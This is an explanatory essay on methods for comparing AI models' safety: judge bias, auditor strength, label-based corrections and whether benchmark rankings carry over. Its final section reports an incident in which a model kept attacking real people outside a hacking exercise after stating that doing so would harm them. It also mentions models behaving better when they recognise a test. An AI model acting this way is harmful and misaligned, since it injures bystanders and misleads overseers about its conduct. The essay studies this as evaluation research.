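Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect. A panel of judges from different companies works better. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, self-preference fell and accuracy rose or stayed the same, though some bias remained.

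### Two ways to compare

An evaluator can have a judge score each model's answers separately and then subtract the averages, or show it two answers and ask which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that the second method would be steadier, because scores for single answers would probably fluctuate more when the judge changed. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers significantly more when they saw two answers side by side, possibly because this makes their own easier to recognize. An argument for comparing two models therefore doesn't always support asking a judge to compare their answers directly.

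Side-by-side verdicts also can't show whether a judge is choosing the better answer or the style it likes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for a standard statistical model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends on the gap between their appeal:

**appeal = quality + c × elaboration**

Here c measures the judge's preference for elaborate answers. If elaborate answers usually win, they may be better, or the judge may like elaboration. More comparisons cannot separate these explanations, because lowering c and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Analysts who report "debiased" rankings have therefore had to assume how quality relates to style, whether or not they say so.

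The bias toward elaborate answers can be large. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, preferred the more elaborate one every time. In a test where Xu and colleagues knew which five of 30 answers were best, correcting for elaboration helped five biased judges find, on average, one to one and a half more of those five. The correction made no difference to the strongest judges, which didn't have the bias. It works when quality and elaboration are unrelated, as the test was designed to ensure, but does harm when better answers are more elaborate. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having people label some answers, or by showing the judge the same content in both plain and elaborate form.

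### SimpleAudit, with interchangeable auditors and judges

Some safety tests use a conversation instead of a fixed prompt. Another model, the *auditor*, plays the user and tries to bring out failures over several turns, and a judge then grades the transcript. Both the auditor and the judge can affect a comparison.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied this arrangement for a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model to run on its own computers but has no Norwegian safety benchmark. Their tool, SimpleAudit, tests every candidate with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and grading rules. The judge grades each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The *critical rate* is the share of conversations graded 0.

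Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to check the scores against, so they set three requirements. First, the scores had to separate a normal model from a copy with its refusals disabled. With the two larger local judges and auditors, a run of the normal model outscored a run of the altered copy with a probability of 89% to 100%, depending on the combination. Second, the scores had to depend more on the tested model than on the auditor or judge. Third, the scores had to be stable. For normal models, a single run's score on a scenario typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while a nine-run average differed from it by 0.9.

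To check the second requirement, the researchers used Qwen3.5 models of four sizes as auditors and judges, and normal and altered versions of the three smaller ones as targets. Every auditor and judge was at least as capable as the model it tested. Each combination ran ten times on eight scenarios. The researchers measured each factor's effect with partial η², which divides the variation linked to that factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The three values have different denominators, so they don't have to add up to 1.

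| Models in the analysis | Tested model | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and altered targets | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| The same, with GPT-5 added as auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Normal targets only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The tested model matters most in every row, but the other two factors also matter a great deal. The last row is closest to a buyer's situation, since buyers don't choose between a normal model and a deliberately broken one. In that row, the confidence intervals for the tested model and the auditor just overlap.

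### Does the judge's share cancel?

Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the variation between judges disappears when an evaluator reports the gap between two models instead of their scores. Their evidence is that the two larger Qwen judges often gave a different grade from GPT-5, but usually by only one step. They gave a mild grade or a pass to about 10% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded as serious, and GPT-5 did the same to about 4% of them when it graded them again. If one judge is simply stricter than another by about a step, it lowers both models' scores without changing the gap. But the smallest judge missed 44% of the serious cases, and subtracting one model's score from the other's can't recover those.

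The argument is plausible, but Gautam and colleagues say they did not separately measure how much of the judges' variation cancels. Their statistical model couldn't have shown this directly, because it estimates one average effect for each judge, and that effect cancels when the same judge scores both models. The error doesn't cancel if a judge is strict with one model and lenient with another. Estimating that error would require a separate term for each pairing of judge and tested model, and the analysis didn't include any. GPT-5 is also a language model, so mistakes that all the judges made would not show up as disagreement.

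### An auditor that is too strong to rank models

An auditor causes a different problem from a judge because it changes how often the models fail, not just how their failures are scored. A weak auditor may never push a model hard enough to make it fail, while a strong one can make every model fail. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the normal models' scores bunched together near the bottom of the scale. Giving an attacker hundreds of tries has a similar effect.

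Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor is the most important choice in a comparison and should match the ability of the models under test. An evaluator who wants to know how bad a model's worst behaviour could be instead needs the strongest available auditor, because it will find the most failures. One test may therefore be good for ranking two models and poor for estimating the risk of either, or the reverse. A vendor could also mislead by choosing a weak auditor, which makes any model look safe. Gautam and colleagues want evaluators to name the auditor so that a critic can repeat the test with a stronger one.

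### Borealis against Gemma 3

Gautam and colleagues tested the method by comparing Borealis with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran 36 Norwegian scenarios on healthcare, public services, language and safety, ten times each. The largest Qwen model was both auditor and judge, so neither Borealis nor Gemma graded itself.

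| Size | Score gap, all scenarios | Critical-rate gap, all scenarios | Score gap, language | Critical-rate gap, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

The figures are Borealis minus Gemma 3 in percentage points, so a positive score gap and a negative critical-rate gap both favour Borealis. Borealis leads overall at every size, although its lead at 1 billion parameters is within the variation between runs. On the language scenarios, Gemma has the lower critical rate at three of the four sizes. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis has a better average language score but more critical failures, so which model is safer depends on which measure the agency cares about.

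The 3.8-point gap on language is weaker evidence than it looks. The published figures imply eight language scenarios with ten runs each, so the gap is three conversations out of 80, and those 80 cover only eight situations. The overall advantage of the three larger Borealis models has better support, at least on the scenarios tested.

The agency also needs to know how well the winner did on the test, which the six-point lead doesn't show. The best model, Borealis at 27 billion parameters, scored 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3% of conversations. Gautam and colleagues warn against treating that score as a property of the model, because it depends on the auditor, judge and scenarios, but it does show that the model did badly on this test.

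A separate experiment shows why a neutral judge is useful. With a Qwen judge, Qwen models averaged 68 to 84 on English scenarios, while Gemma models averaged 8 to 24. The two families scored much closer together on Norwegian scenarios. The judge's preference for its own family may have contributed to the English gap, but it would have to be much stronger in English than in Norwegian to explain the pattern. Because the experiment used only one judge, we can't tell how much of the gap came from that preference and how much from a real difference in safety.

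### Why Petri's scores are relative

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, also uses an auditor and a judge, but its main purpose is to find worrying behaviour for people to examine. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that Petri's scores are mainly meaningful in relative terms. The level of a score depends on how many of the starting scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave, and that mix is "largely arbitrary".

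In the simplest case, an error cancels because it multiplies both models' scores by the same factor. Suppose one model deceives the user in 20% of the scenarios where deception is possible, and another in 10%. If deception is possible in half of a suite's scenarios, they score 10% and 5%. If it is possible in a tenth, they score 2% and 1%. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but it stays the same only if the mix of scenarios favours neither model. A suite with many scenarios about money and few about medicine will favour a model that is honest about money and dishonest about medicine.

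Anthropic tried to reduce favouritism by using two auditors, one of its own models and one of OpenAI's, and three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each tested model went through 181 scenarios with each auditor and received 1,086 sets of scores. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's preference for its own model family but doesn't remove it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

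Gautam and colleagues tested Petri's 38 measures against their three requirements, and only some passed. The "concerning" measure separated normal models from altered ones almost perfectly. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended strongly on the tested model but mostly failed to separate the two groups, and seemed to track capability instead of safety. For "admirable", the judge accounted for at least as much of the variation as the tested model did. Some Petri scores are therefore unsuitable for ranking models, even if they are read relatively, as advised.

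### Correcting the scores with human labels

If evaluators knew a judge's error rates, they could work backwards from a score to the true failure rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction rearranges the first formula in this section:

**true rate = (score − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)**

For A, (8.0 − 5)/(80 − 5) gives 4%. But people have to check a sample of responses to estimate the error rates, and when failures are rare, a small mistake in the FPR changes the result a lot. If the evaluator put the FPR at 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.7% for A and 0.7% for B, rather than the true rates of 4% and 2%. Estimating the FPR to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 human verdicts on acceptable responses.

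The gap between the corrected rates is still 2.0 points. A mistake of this size about a shared judge makes both absolute estimates badly wrong but barely changes the difference between them, which is why supporters favor comparison. The evaluator still has to show that the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the judge is harsher on B and ranks the models wrongly as a result, correcting both scores with one pair of error rates leaves them in the wrong order, because both scores get the same linear adjustment. Correcting the order requires labels for each model's own responses.

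Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the score directly. Suppose people check 500 of A's responses and find 20 failures where the judge flagged 40. The judge has overstated the failure rate by 4 points, so the evaluator subtracts 4 points from the failure rate it reports on thousands of responses that nobody checked. This removes the bias on average, but this judge is so noisy that the result is less precise than the 500 human verdicts alone, with a standard error of about 1.0 point instead of 0.9. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, and with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than one from the human verdicts alone.

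*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using the human labels to rule out implausible values. The method adds a little bias but reduces random error. The basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that allows the judge's reliability to vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

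### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings. Suppose the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested model's responses are acceptable, and at least half the time. Then no unbiased correction based on a random sample can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best possible correction is worth as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

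**1/(1 − ρ²)**

and under that condition ρ² is at most 0.5.

Safe models easily meet the condition. The judge in the worked example classifies 94.4% of A's responses correctly, but 96% of A's responses are acceptable, so a judge that passed everything without reading it would be right more often. Since ρ² is about 0.29 for A and 0.18 for B, even unlimited verdicts would help only as much as about 42% more human labels for A and 22% more for B. This judge helps less with safer models, so labelling costs are hardest to reduce for the models that evaluators most need to distinguish.

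In experiments on MMLU and on a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that judges with yes-or-no verdicts saved less than half the labels in every case but one, in which leading models judged a much weaker model. The possible saving is larger when judging is much easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

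The proof also assumes that people check responses at random, which wastes effort when failures are rare. An evaluator could instead have people read every response the judge flags, which for A and B is 145 out of 2,000. Removing the false alarms leaves 32 real failures for A and 16 for B, so the ratio is 2 again. This works even if the judge raises more false alarms on B, because people remove those too. It doesn't catch the failures the judge missed, which number 8 for A and 4 for B if the judge misses the same share of each model's failures. To check whether it does, people would have to look for those 12 failures among the 1,855 responses it passed.

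## Whether rankings carry over to other tests and to real use

Even if people have checked every verdict and assistant B does fail less often than assistant A on the 1,000 prompts, the hospital still has to judge whether B would fail less often on its patients' questions, which are not in any test suite. The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from image recognition. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and most of it concerns what models can do rather than how safe they are.

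### Hardt's thesis

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the case for rankings in an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) covers the subject. In a traditional benchmark, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about this method, including that builders tune their models to the test and that scores misrepresent what models can do. But benchmarks guided a decade of real progress in image recognition, which he thinks needs explaining.

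His explanation is that scores rarely carry over to a new dataset, even a similar one, but rankings usually do. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He limits this claim to the period before language models and doubts that it still holds.

### New pictures for old models

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of whether rankings hold on new test data. ImageNet tests whether a model can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 does the same with tiny pictures and ten categories. Developers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected new pictures from the same sources, had people label them under the original instructions, and used them to test models built for the old benchmarks.

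| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 34 | 67 |
| Best model's accuracy, old pictures | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| The same model's accuracy, new pictures | 95.5% | 72.2% |
| Largest change in rank | 4 places | 5 places |
| Pairs of models that swapped order | 25 of 561 | 39 of 2,211 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, but about 96% of the pairs of models on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet kept the same order. When models got five guesses per ImageNet picture, the largest change in rank was eight places.

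This study's tables show that accuracy fell but ranks barely changed, yet some later papers cite it for the opposite result. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as showing that "ranks fall under modest distributional shift".

The order was least stable at the top. The four best ImageNet models scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on the old pictures. On the new ones, five of the six pairs among them switched order, and the model that had been fourth came first. A buyer who had picked the original leader would have given up almost no accuracy, because all four scored within about 0.1 points of each other on the new pictures. But a published ranking of models with nearly equal scores is a poor guide to which will come first elsewhere.

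The ranking also carried over better than the difference or ratio between error rates. On CIFAR-10, the best model misclassified 1.6% of the old pictures and VGG, an older design, misclassified 7.0%. On the new pictures, they misclassified 4.5% and 15.1%. The difference nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.6 percentage points, while the ratio fell from about 4.4 to 3.4.

Models probably lost accuracy on the new ImageNet test because its pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues first suspected that builders had tuned their models too closely to the old pictures, but the newest models, which had been tuned the most, lost the least accuracy. The researchers made three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. They varied how many of the people checking each picture had agreed that it showed its category. Compared with the old test, average accuracy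 was 12 points lower on the version with the least agreement and 2 points higher on the version with the most. On all three, a model's old score predicted its new one well.

Recht and colleagues had kept their new pictures as close to the old ones as they could. Salaudeen and Hardt instead made ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, and full of noisy data from the web. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. According to Hardt's essay, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who draw on this research to argue for restricting claims to rankings, add that there were six designs and that the gains from one to another were similar on both datasets.

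ImageNot is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, but weaker evidence that a ranking will hold for a buyer. The six designs had each improved on earlier results, so the gaps between them were probably large. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained each design on the new data, whereas a buyer such as a hospital uses a finished model as it is.

### One skill or several

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order holds. Suppose each AI model has a single level of skill s, and the difficulty of a test's pictures follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. A model's accuracy is then

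**accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²))**

where Φ is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every score. But s is the only term that differs between models, so the more skilled model always scores higher. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The ranking of two models can change on another test or in real use if models have more than one relevant skill. For example, a test of models A and B might have half its prompts about cybercrime and half about self-harm.

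| | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime requests | 7% | 1% |
| Self-harm requests | 1% | 3% |
| Test suite (half of each) | 4% | 2% |
| Helpline (10% cybercrime, 90% self-harm) | 1.6% | 2.8% |

B is safer than A on the test but less safe on the helpline. In this example, B is safer only where more than a quarter of the relevant requests concern cybercrime.

The mix of questions affects real rankings too. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) sorted the questions in two language tests by six properties, including difficulty and length. For each property, they divided the questions into ten groups, such as from easiest to hardest, and scored 125 models on one test and 10 on the other. Changing the mix altered both scores and rankings by more than random sampling would explain. Few real test suites differ as much as the easiest and hardest tenths of one test, so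 changes this large may not be typical.

### When one model has prepared for the test

In the ImageNet era, competing models usually learned from the same training set. But the makers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so one model may have seen thousands of exercises like those in a test while another has seen few. Hardt compares such models to two students, one of whom does better in an exam only because they prepared more.

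Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by preparing every model equally. For each benchmark, they

1. took up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples, which are separate from its test questions
2. *fine-tuned* every model on them, which means continuing its training, for five passes through the examples
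3. repeated this at three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions
4. gave that version the test and ranked the results.

They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To measure how well two rankings agree, they used Kendall's τ:

**τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order**

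A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. When Zhang and colleagues tested the models as they were, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of pairs were in the same order on both. After they prepared the models equally, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation rather than different mathematical skills.

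After fine-tuning, the models' scores also looked more like the result of a single underlying skill. One statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on it. Before fine-tuning, the rankings on the 24 benchmarks agreed only modestly with how well the models predicted recently written text, with an average τ of 0.48. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.74.

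The study covered fairly small models, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out six candidate benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Outsiders often can't fine-tune commercial models, and many newer benchmarks have no training examples.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a method that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers and not others. The model first practises on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each test question several times, without seeing the correct answer, and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one.

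The new method made rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much better. Its scores also varied less with the choice of training data than those from ordinary fine-tuning. On another mathematics test, changing the fine-tuning data shifted one model's score by over 16 percentage points, while changing the single practice question used in the new method shifted it by less than one point. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel let them practise on half of a test and scored them on the other half, with nearly the same results.

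They then compared a base model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by about 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished once every model had gone through the same preparation. One version, trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its advantage.

### Potential and behaviour

These methods rank models by potential, meaning how well they do after equal preparation, but a hospital that installs a model as released needs to know how the released version behaves. For a user who won't train the model further, the 27-point lead is real, even if it reflects practice rather than deeper ability.

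Equal preparation could also erase the difference that a safety comparison is meant to find. If an evaluator trained both A and B to refuse dangerous requests, both might refuse nearly all of them. The ranking would then show which model more readily learns to refuse, but the hospital would install neither of these trained versions. The majority-vote method could do more harm, because if a model usually complied with a dangerous request, the vote would reward it for complying more consistently.

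Preparing a model for a capability test interferes with the measurement, but preparing it for a safety test is partly what the buyer is paying for, provided the preparation also works on requests the developer never saw. So an evaluator who suspects that a developer trained a model on a particular safety suite would do better to write new prompts than to give every model the same extra training.

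When a developer lets anyone download a model, its potential matters to safety because users can fine-tune it. The released version's refusals are therefore weak evidence of what a determined criminal could get from it. Fine-tuning several such models on the same hacking exercises and then testing them would show which one a criminal could make most useful for hacking.

An earlier version of the paper (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommended making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking. The 2026 version presents it as a complement to testing models as they are, which remains useful for judging whether a model is ready for immediate use.

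### Rankings of AI agents

A small part of a benchmark can predict how AI agents rank on all of it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested this on eight agent benchmarks. With well-chosen tasks, the lowest rank correlation (τ) was 0.80, which means at least 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order, even when predictions of their scores became much worse. This can cut the cost of testing, but it is weaker evidence that rankings carry over to real use, because a workplace differs from a benchmark much more than the selected tasks do.

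Agreement between different tests varies far more. The results below use Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is based on how many places each system moves. Spearman values are usually further from zero than Kendall's τ for the same rankings, so the two aren't directly comparable. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduced a test of how well agents understand what they see, and Patel and colleagues collected the other results.

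| Rankings compared | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| AgentVQA and a test on charts | 0.44 |
| AgentVQA and a test of graduate-level science | 0.59 |
| AgentVQA and a test of general visual reasoning | 0.67 |
| AgentVQA's spatial planning tasks and similar tasks in an interactive test | 0.895 |
| Pairs of benchmarks among six for agents | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| Public and hidden results of a contest, planning track | 0.69 |
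| Public and hidden results of the same contest, execution track | −0.13 |

The high figure in the fourth row comes from comparing 12 models on two sets of tasks that require the same kind of skill. The lower figures for AgentVQA come from comparing it with broader tests. For a buyer, this suggests that a test's resemblance to the intended job matters more than its general reputation.

In the contest, 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. A public leaderboard ranked the teams, and the organizers then ranked them again on a hidden evaluation. On the planning track, the two rankings agreed moderately well, although scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. The 20 teams in that analysis had only eight different public scores, so many of them were tied on the public leaderboard.

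On the execution track, the public ranking was not useful for predicting the hidden one. But the comparison included only 13 teams, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with either moderate agreement or a substantial reversal. Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

### Eleven models, three sets of patients

Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, studied a choice much like the hospital's. A patient swallows a capsule containing a camera, and a model sorts the pictures into categories such as bleeding, ulcer or normal. Hanson and Jha trained 11 image models on data from a Norwegian hospital, then ranked them on other videos from that hospital, on patients in Delhi, and on patients at two sites in Germany. All three rankings used the same eight categories.

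| Model | Rank in Norway | Rank in Delhi | Rank in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The Norwegian and German rankings correlated fairly well (0.70), but the Delhi ranking correlated only weakly with either (0.19 with the Norwegian and 0.26 with the German). A hospital in Delhi that chose the top model from either the Norwegian or the German ranking would have got the fifth-best of the 11 models, because the same model led both.

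Some of this instability is probably noise. When Hanson and Jha split the Norwegian data in two, trained the models on each half and tested them on the other, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. With 11 models, correlations of 0.19 and 0.26 can't be statistically distinguished from zero or from a moderate correlation. In a second experiment, with 11 models trained on mixed data from several countries, the correlation between the Delhi and Germany rankings was −0.21, which is just as imprecise.

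The contrast with ImageNet has at least two likely causes. Recht and colleagues matched their new pictures to the old ones, whereas the three medical datasets came from different patients, cameras and labelling practices. The ImageNet models also ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old pictures, and gaps that large are hard to reverse on a new test. Buyers usually need help choosing between close rivals in an unfamiliar setting, where rankings are least dependable.

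### How weak models can reorder the leaders

Most language models now do many jobs, so benchmark builders often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Economists have long known that every voting system has paradoxes, and some of these paradoxes also affect benchmarks. For example, adding weak models can change which leading model ranks first.

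Suppose a safety benchmark ranks models on three hazards and averages the ranks, with the lowest average winning. When only models A and B are tested, A ranks first on fraud and hate speech, and B ranks first on self-harm. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. The evaluator then adds two weaker models, C and D, that still do better than A on self-harm.

| | Fraud | Hate speech | Self-harm | Average rank |
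|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging failure rates instead of ranks would prevent this, because C's and D's results wouldn't affect A's or B's average. But the evaluator would then have to decide how many failures on fraud are as bad as one on self-harm, a judgement about severity that was hidden in the ranks.

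According to Hardt's essay, a combined ranking necessarily becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes of this kind as its tasks become more varied. He concludes that the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. The hospital can avoid the problem by comparing A and B directly on the hazards it cares about.

### From capability rankings to safety rankings

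Almost all the evidence on whether rankings carry over comes from tests of capability. None of the studies described here compares a safety ranking with real incidents or how models behave in ordinary use. The ImageNet results therefore give some reason to expect a more capable model to stay more capable elsewhere, but little reason to expect a safer model to stay safer.

Safety rankings may carry over less well. Larger models trained with more computing power tend to be better at many tasks, but nobody has shown that a similar common factor makes a model safer across fraud, self-harm and cyberattacks. Desai and colleagues found that even safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Attackers also look for the requests a model handles worst, so the requests it receives depend on its weaknesses. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in real use.

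Desai and colleagues found a link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests a general level of caution that could carry over between settings. A ranking by caution might then be stable, but it would partly reward models for refusing harmless requests.

Developers could test directly whether rankings carry over to real use by comparing their models' safety scores with failure rates in real conversations. Suppose model A fails in 0.04% of all conversations and model B in 0.02%. Users send different requests to each model, so the evaluator can't pair the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the evaluator would need to judge about 118,000 randomly chosen conversations with each model. A large developer could do this, but most outsiders couldn't. Public incident reports are a poor substitute, because they rarely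 include how many relevant requests a model received, and a company that monitors its model closely will find more failures than one that doesn't.

Even then, the result would cover only one pair of models. Researchers would need similar data on many models from several companies to learn whether safety rankings carry over in general. As the maintenance contest shows, a correlation based on only 13 systems leaves a lot of uncertainty.

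Patel and colleagues propose judging a benchmark by its *predictive validity*, which they define as the correlation between a ranking on the benchmark and a ranking on cases outside it. They suggest three checks for agents, and an evaluator could adapt them to a safety suite without any data on real use:

- rank the models on some of the prompts and see whether the order holds on the rest
- leave out one hazard, such as fraud, and see whether the ranking on the others predicts it
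- reword the prompts without changing what they ask for, and see whether the order survives.

Patel and colleagues consider the first check the weakest because passing it shows little, although failing it is strong evidence against the ranking. The second check is closest to the hospital's problem. If B is safer than A on eleven kinds of hazard but not on the twelfth, the hospital has a specific reason to doubt that B will be safer on questions outside those twelve.

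## What happens when the two systems differ in kind

The hospital's two assistants have so far been similar enough to take the same test. Suppose that assistant A only answers questions, while B can also open patients' records, book appointments and send messages. If an evaluator gave both the same 1,000 prompts and subtracted one score from the other, the prompts would cover everything A can do but only a small part of what B can do. For measurement purposes, two systems differ in kind when the same task doesn't measure the same thing in both. Giving them the same test then no longer ensures that the errors in their scores are shared.

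### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychologists face this problem when they compare people who speak different languages or grew up in different cultures. They say that a test has *measurement invariance* if its items (the individual questions or tasks) work the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI models tests written for people, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. It relies on a standard model of a test score:

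**score on an item = intercept + loading × trait + noise**

The trait is whatever the test is meant to measure, such as ability or caution. The loading is how strongly an item's score depends on the trait, and the intercept is the part of the score that doesn't depend on it. If two systems have the same loadings and intercepts, a difference between their average scores reflects a difference in the trait. If only the loadings match, one system may score higher on some items even when both have the same level of the trait, so the averages aren't comparable.

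An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it works differently for two groups with the same ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that such items can bias estimates of language models' abilities and distort comparisons.

For example, two agents that are equally good at hacking might take a test of 100 challenges. They submit 80 answers as plain text and 20 as files, and the second agent's software often damages the files.

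| | First agent solves | Second agent solves |
|---|---|---|
| 80 text challenges | 40 | 40 |
| 20 file challenges | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 44 |

The second agent looks six points less capable. An analyst can check for DIF by matching the agents on the rest of the test and comparing them on the suspect items. Here the agents tie on the text challenges, so the gap on the file challenges suggests DIF. But with only 20 file challenges, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

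An analyst also can't tell from the numbers which items are faulty. One who trusted the file challenges would conclude that the first agent is better at hacking and that the text challenges unfairly favour the second. Someone has to find the damaged files to settle the question.

AI models can differ in this way on a large share of a test. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four language models from different companies answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people. When the models had only demographic descriptions of those people, between 16 and 22 of the 44 loadings, which measure how strongly each item reflects its trait, differed significantly between each pair of models. The study tested personality rather than safety, but it is a reason not to assume that a question works the same way in every model.

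### What a model says and what an agent does

A chat model can only make mistakes in what it writes, but an agent can also make them in what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of its July 2026 incident shows how far a single model's words and actions can diverge. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They paused the exercise shortly before a key step and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, most of them suggesting that the target was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

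With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap.

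On a test made up of questions, Mythos 5 would have scored well for judgement in the same situation in which it attacked. An evaluator therefore can't treat a gap between one system's answers and another system's actions as a difference in safety.

Giving both models tools makes the comparison fairer, but the result then depends partly on the scaffold that connects each model to its tools. *Model or Scaffold* (2026) cites an analysis of a well-known software repair test in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 30 percentage points. In that analysis, the leading systems were too close for paired tests to rank them. The choice of scaffold can therefore affect the score more than the choice between leading models.

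*Model or Scaffold* divides the variation in agents' ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. When two models use the same scaffold, its effect cancels out of the comparison, as a shared judge's strictness does, unless the scaffold suits one model better than the other.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) also separated models from scaffolds, using results from 38 models in 112 combinations. Its estimates of the models' abilities correlated at 0.974 with estimates from a single fixed scaffold. The paper suggests this figure may be so high partly because each model had only about three scaffolds on average. The agreement also doesn't show that the fixed scaffold was equally fair to every model.

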